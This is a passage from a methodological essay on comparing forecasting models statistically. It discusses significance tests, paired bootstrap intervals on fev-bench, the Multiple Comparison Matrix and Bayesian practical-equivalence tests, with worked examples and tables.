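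With enough data, even a trivial difference becomes significant. On a dataset about hepatitis, Benavoli and colleagues obtained a p-value of 0.077 from 15 of the 100 rounds and 0.048 from all of them, although almost all the differences were under one percentage point. Suppose one model's MASE is 0.001 lower than another's on average, and the differences vary across series with a standard deviation of 0.055, as they do between A and B. A t-test gives a p-value of 0.96 on ten series and below 0.0001 on 48,000. The improvement is roughly a tenth of a percent in both cases.

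This objection is strong for tests that treat each series in M4 or M5 as a row, but it has little force for a benchmark with 28 independent datasets, which usually cannot detect small differences. Benavoli and colleagues add that the null hypothesis is practically always false, since no two classifiers are exactly equally accurate. Even so, a significant result is evidence about which of the two is better, which we did not know before the experiment.

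Readers also tend to take "not significant" to mean "equal". Benavoli and colleagues got almost the same p-value on two datasets, 0.622 and 0.598, but the differences between the classifiers were more spread out on the second, so there was less reason to think the classifiers were equivalent there.

A non-significant result can be consistent with a wide range of differences, as models B and C in the example show. Their p-value is about 0.4, and each wins five datasets. C's average error is 0.021 higher than B's, with a 95% interval from −0.025 to 0.067, so C's error could be anywhere from 3% lower than B's to 8% higher. Most users would not call two models equal if one's error might be 8% higher.

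### Bootstrap intervals for the win rate and skill score

*fev-bench* also calculates the win rate and skill score for each pair of models. For a pair, the win rate is the share of tasks on which one model beats the other, and the skill score uses the other model as its baseline instead of the seasonal naive forecast. The skill score limits each error ratio to between 0.01 and 100 so that a single failed forecast can't dominate the result.

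Shchur and colleagues attach an interval to both measures with a paired bootstrap:

1. Draw 100 tasks at random from the benchmark's 100, with replacement, so that some tasks appear several times and others not at all. Keep all the models' scores on a task together.
2. Calculate the win rate and skill score for the pair of models on the drawn tasks.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

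They publish intervals only for pairs of models, because an interval around one model's average score ignores the correlation between models. They prefer their approach to the Nemenyi test because that test is often conservative and gives only a yes or no for each pair.

The top three of the paper's 21 models have the following scores. Win rates are averages over all 20 opponents, and skill scores are relative to the seasonal naive forecast.

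| Model | Win rate, quantile loss | Skill score, quantile loss | Win rate, MASE | Skill score, MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 91.4% | 47.3% | 87.2% | 35.5% |
| TiRex | 83.3% | 42.6% | 77.0% | 30.0% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 79.6% | 42.2% | 76.1% | 30.2% |

Under the quantile loss, the intervals separate Chronos-2 from every other model but do not separate TiRex from TimesFM-2.5. Shchur and colleagues conclude that either TiRex or TimesFM-2.5 could come second on a different selection of tasks. The skill scores are consistent with this, implying that Chronos-2's error is about 8% lower than TiRex's, while TiRex's is less than 1% lower than TimesFM-2.5's. Under MASE, TiRex has a higher win rate than TimesFM-2.5 but a lower skill score.

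A reliable difference may not apply to a particular user. Chronos-2 can use covariates, which are additional series such as prices or weather forecasts, and most of the other pretrained models ignore them. On the 42 tasks with covariates that change over time, its skill score was 47.0% with them and 40.9% without. A company that has data only on its past sales should expect a smaller advantage. Amazon researchers developed both Chronos-2 and fev-bench, and the benchmark's emphasis on covariates suits the model.

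The main weakness of these intervals is that the bootstrap draws tasks as if they were independent. Of the 100 tasks, 15 come from BOOMLET, a collection of monitoring data from computer systems, six from UK COVID-19 statistics and six from the retailer Favorita. ETT and the Texas electricity grid contribute four each. If a model does unusually well on BOOMLET by chance, a bootstrap sample will usually contain about 15 of its tasks, all affected by the same chance result, and the intervals will be too narrow.

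If the correlation between tasks from the same source is 0.14, the median across pairs of leading models on GIFT-Eval, the intervals should be about a quarter wider. At a correlation of 0.5, they should be about 70% wider. Wider intervals would still not separate TiRex from TimesFM-2.5, but an interval that only just excludes zero could then include it. A better procedure resamples whole sources with all their tasks, although in Sikder and Pillutla's simulations even a bootstrap over datasets produced somewhat too many false positives.

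For models A and B in the example, the bootstrap resamples the ten datasets with replacement. A's win rate against B is 80%, with an interval from 50% to 100%, which just includes the 50% expected if the models were equally good. This agrees with the sign test's p-value of 0.109. A's skill score against B is 5.6%, with an interval from 1.6% to 9.5%.

With so few datasets, the percentile bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow, even when the datasets are independent. It slightly underestimates the variation between datasets and, unlike Student's t distribution, does not allow for the uncertainty of that estimate. An interval based on the t distribution runs from 0.7% to 10.4%, and the bootstrap interval is about 18% narrower.

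If each dataset were entered at four horizons with identical results, the bootstrap intervals would again be too narrow. The interval for the win rate would shrink to 67.5% to 92.5%, and the one for the skill score to 3.6% to 7.6%. Resampling whole datasets instead of rows would restore the original intervals.

### The Multiple Comparison Matrix

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues propose replacing the critical difference diagram with a grid that has a cell for every pair of models. Each cell contains three numbers:

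- the difference between the two models' average scores
- the number of datasets on which the row's model wins, ties and loses
- the p-value of a Wilcoxon test, without correction for the number of pairs.

The grid orders the models by average score, colours each cell by the size of the difference and prints the cell in bold if the p-value is below 0.05. The numbers in a cell don't depend on which other models are present. An author proposing a new model can show only that model's row, with one cell for each competitor.

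Three of the cells in their example, which compares time series classifiers on 108 datasets, show why they give all three numbers:

| Compared with InceptionTime | Difference in average accuracy (percentage points) | Wins, ties, losses | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiROCKET | 1.60 | 65, 9, 34 | 0.0008 |
| ROCKET | 0.41 | 58, 7, 43 | 0.155 |
| H-InceptionTime | 0.33 | 51, 21, 36 | 0.049 |

H-InceptionTime is significantly better than InceptionTime at the 5% level but ROCKET is not, even though ROCKET has the larger average lead and more wins. A critical difference diagram would show each model's mean rank and which pairs a bar connects, but not how much the models differ in accuracy.

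Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues see a case for leaving out the p-value but kept it because removing it would be "a step too far for many". They want readers to treat it only as a description of the scores. If readers use it to pick out the significant cells, the problem of multiple comparisons returns, and a grid for ten equally good models would contain about two bold cells on average.

Ranking forecasting models by the geometric mean of their error ratios is somewhat safer than ranking them by average error, because a single failed run or difficult dataset usually affects the geometric mean less.

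For the example table, A's row looks like this:

| A (average MASE 0.807) against | B (0.849) | C (0.870) | D (0.987) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in average MASE | 0.042 | 0.063 | 0.180 |
| Wins, ties, losses | 8, 0, 2 | 9, 0, 1 | 9, 0, 1 |
| Wilcoxon p-value, uncorrected | 0.049 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

A's lead over B is about 5% of B's error. The row shows that A's lead over C is only slightly larger, which is hard to guess from p-values of 0.049 and 0.004. The matrix doesn't show how uncertain the 0.042 difference is, but an author can easily add an interval for it.

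### Practical equivalence

Demšar recommended significance tests in 2006, but *Time for a Change*, which he later wrote with Benavoli and others, argues for abandoning them. It proposes calculating the probability, given the scores, that one model is better by an amount that matters, which is what researchers usually want to know. The researcher first defines a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter. In the paper's hepatitis example, the region covers differences in accuracy of less than one percentage point.

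Their replacement for the Wilcoxon test is the Bayesian signed-rank test:

1. Calculate the difference between the two models on each dataset, and add one artificial dataset, usually with a difference of zero. It represents what the researcher assumed before seeing the scores.
2. Give the datasets random weights that add up to 1.
3. Average the differences of every pair of datasets, as in the Wilcoxon test. Add up the weights of the pairs that favour A by more than the region, of those that fall inside it, and of those that favour B by more than the region.
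4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times. The probability that A is better is the share of repetitions in which A has the largest total. The probabilities that the models are practically equal and that B is better follow in the same way.

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues applied this test to ROCKET and InceptionTime. They found a 77.7% probability that ROCKET is better and a 17.3% probability that the two are practically equal, leaving 5% for InceptionTime. The Wilcoxon test on the same pair gave the p-value of 0.155 in the table above, which would be reported as no significant difference, while the Bayesian result suggests that ROCKET is probably better. The Bayesian test can also provide evidence that two models are practically equal, which an ordinary significance test cannot do.

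The main objection is that someone has to choose the region, and the result depends on it. Before any weighting, the 55 pairs of datasets in the example divide as follows for A and B:

| Region of practical equivalence | Favour A | Practically equal | Favour B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences up to 1% of B's average error | 45 | 3 | 7 |
| Differences up to 5% of B's average error | 29 | 25 | 1 |

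The test would clearly favour A with the narrow region, but much of the probability would move to practical equality with the wide one. An author who tries several regions and reports the most convenient one is selecting results, just like someone who does the same with metrics.

Benavoli and colleagues could reply that the 5% significance level is also arbitrary, and that they know of no principled way to set it. A region at least means something to the user, since a retailer may be able to work out that a 1% lower error saves less than the cost of switching models. But the author of a benchmark does not know each reader's costs, and MASE has no customary region like the one percentage point for accuracy. Intervals avoid this problem because readers can apply their own region to them. A's error is between 0.7% and 10.4% lower than B's, which is inconclusive for a retailer who needs at least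 a 3% improvement but reasonably good news for one who can switch for free.

The Bayesian version, like the Wilcoxon test, treats every dataset as an independent observation, so its probabilities also become too extreme when one dataset at four horizons is counted as four observations. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues noted in 2023 that Bayesian methods did not appear to be widely used for such comparisons. For a paper on a new forecasting model, an interval for the difference is easier to explain than the Bayesian version and requires fewer choices.

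### Writing up A against B

A report comparing A and B should give the two average scores, the difference with an interval, the count of wins and losses, and the number of independent datasets. With only ten datasets, the interval should come from the t distribution instead of the percentile bootstrap. The p-value can follow, with the name of the test and whether the researcher planned the comparison. If the researcher picked A and B after looking at the whole table, the report should give the p-value adjusted for all six pairs, 0.146.

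Armstrong advises authors to omit the word "significant", because readers take it in its everyday sense. The result for A and B doesn't need it:

> On ten independent datasets, model A had an average MASE of 0.807 and model B 0.849. The difference was 0.042, or about 5% of B's error (95% interval 0.003 to 0.081). A had the lower error on eight datasets and B on two. An exact two-sided Wilcoxon test gave p = 0.049, and we planned this single comparison before we saw the scores.
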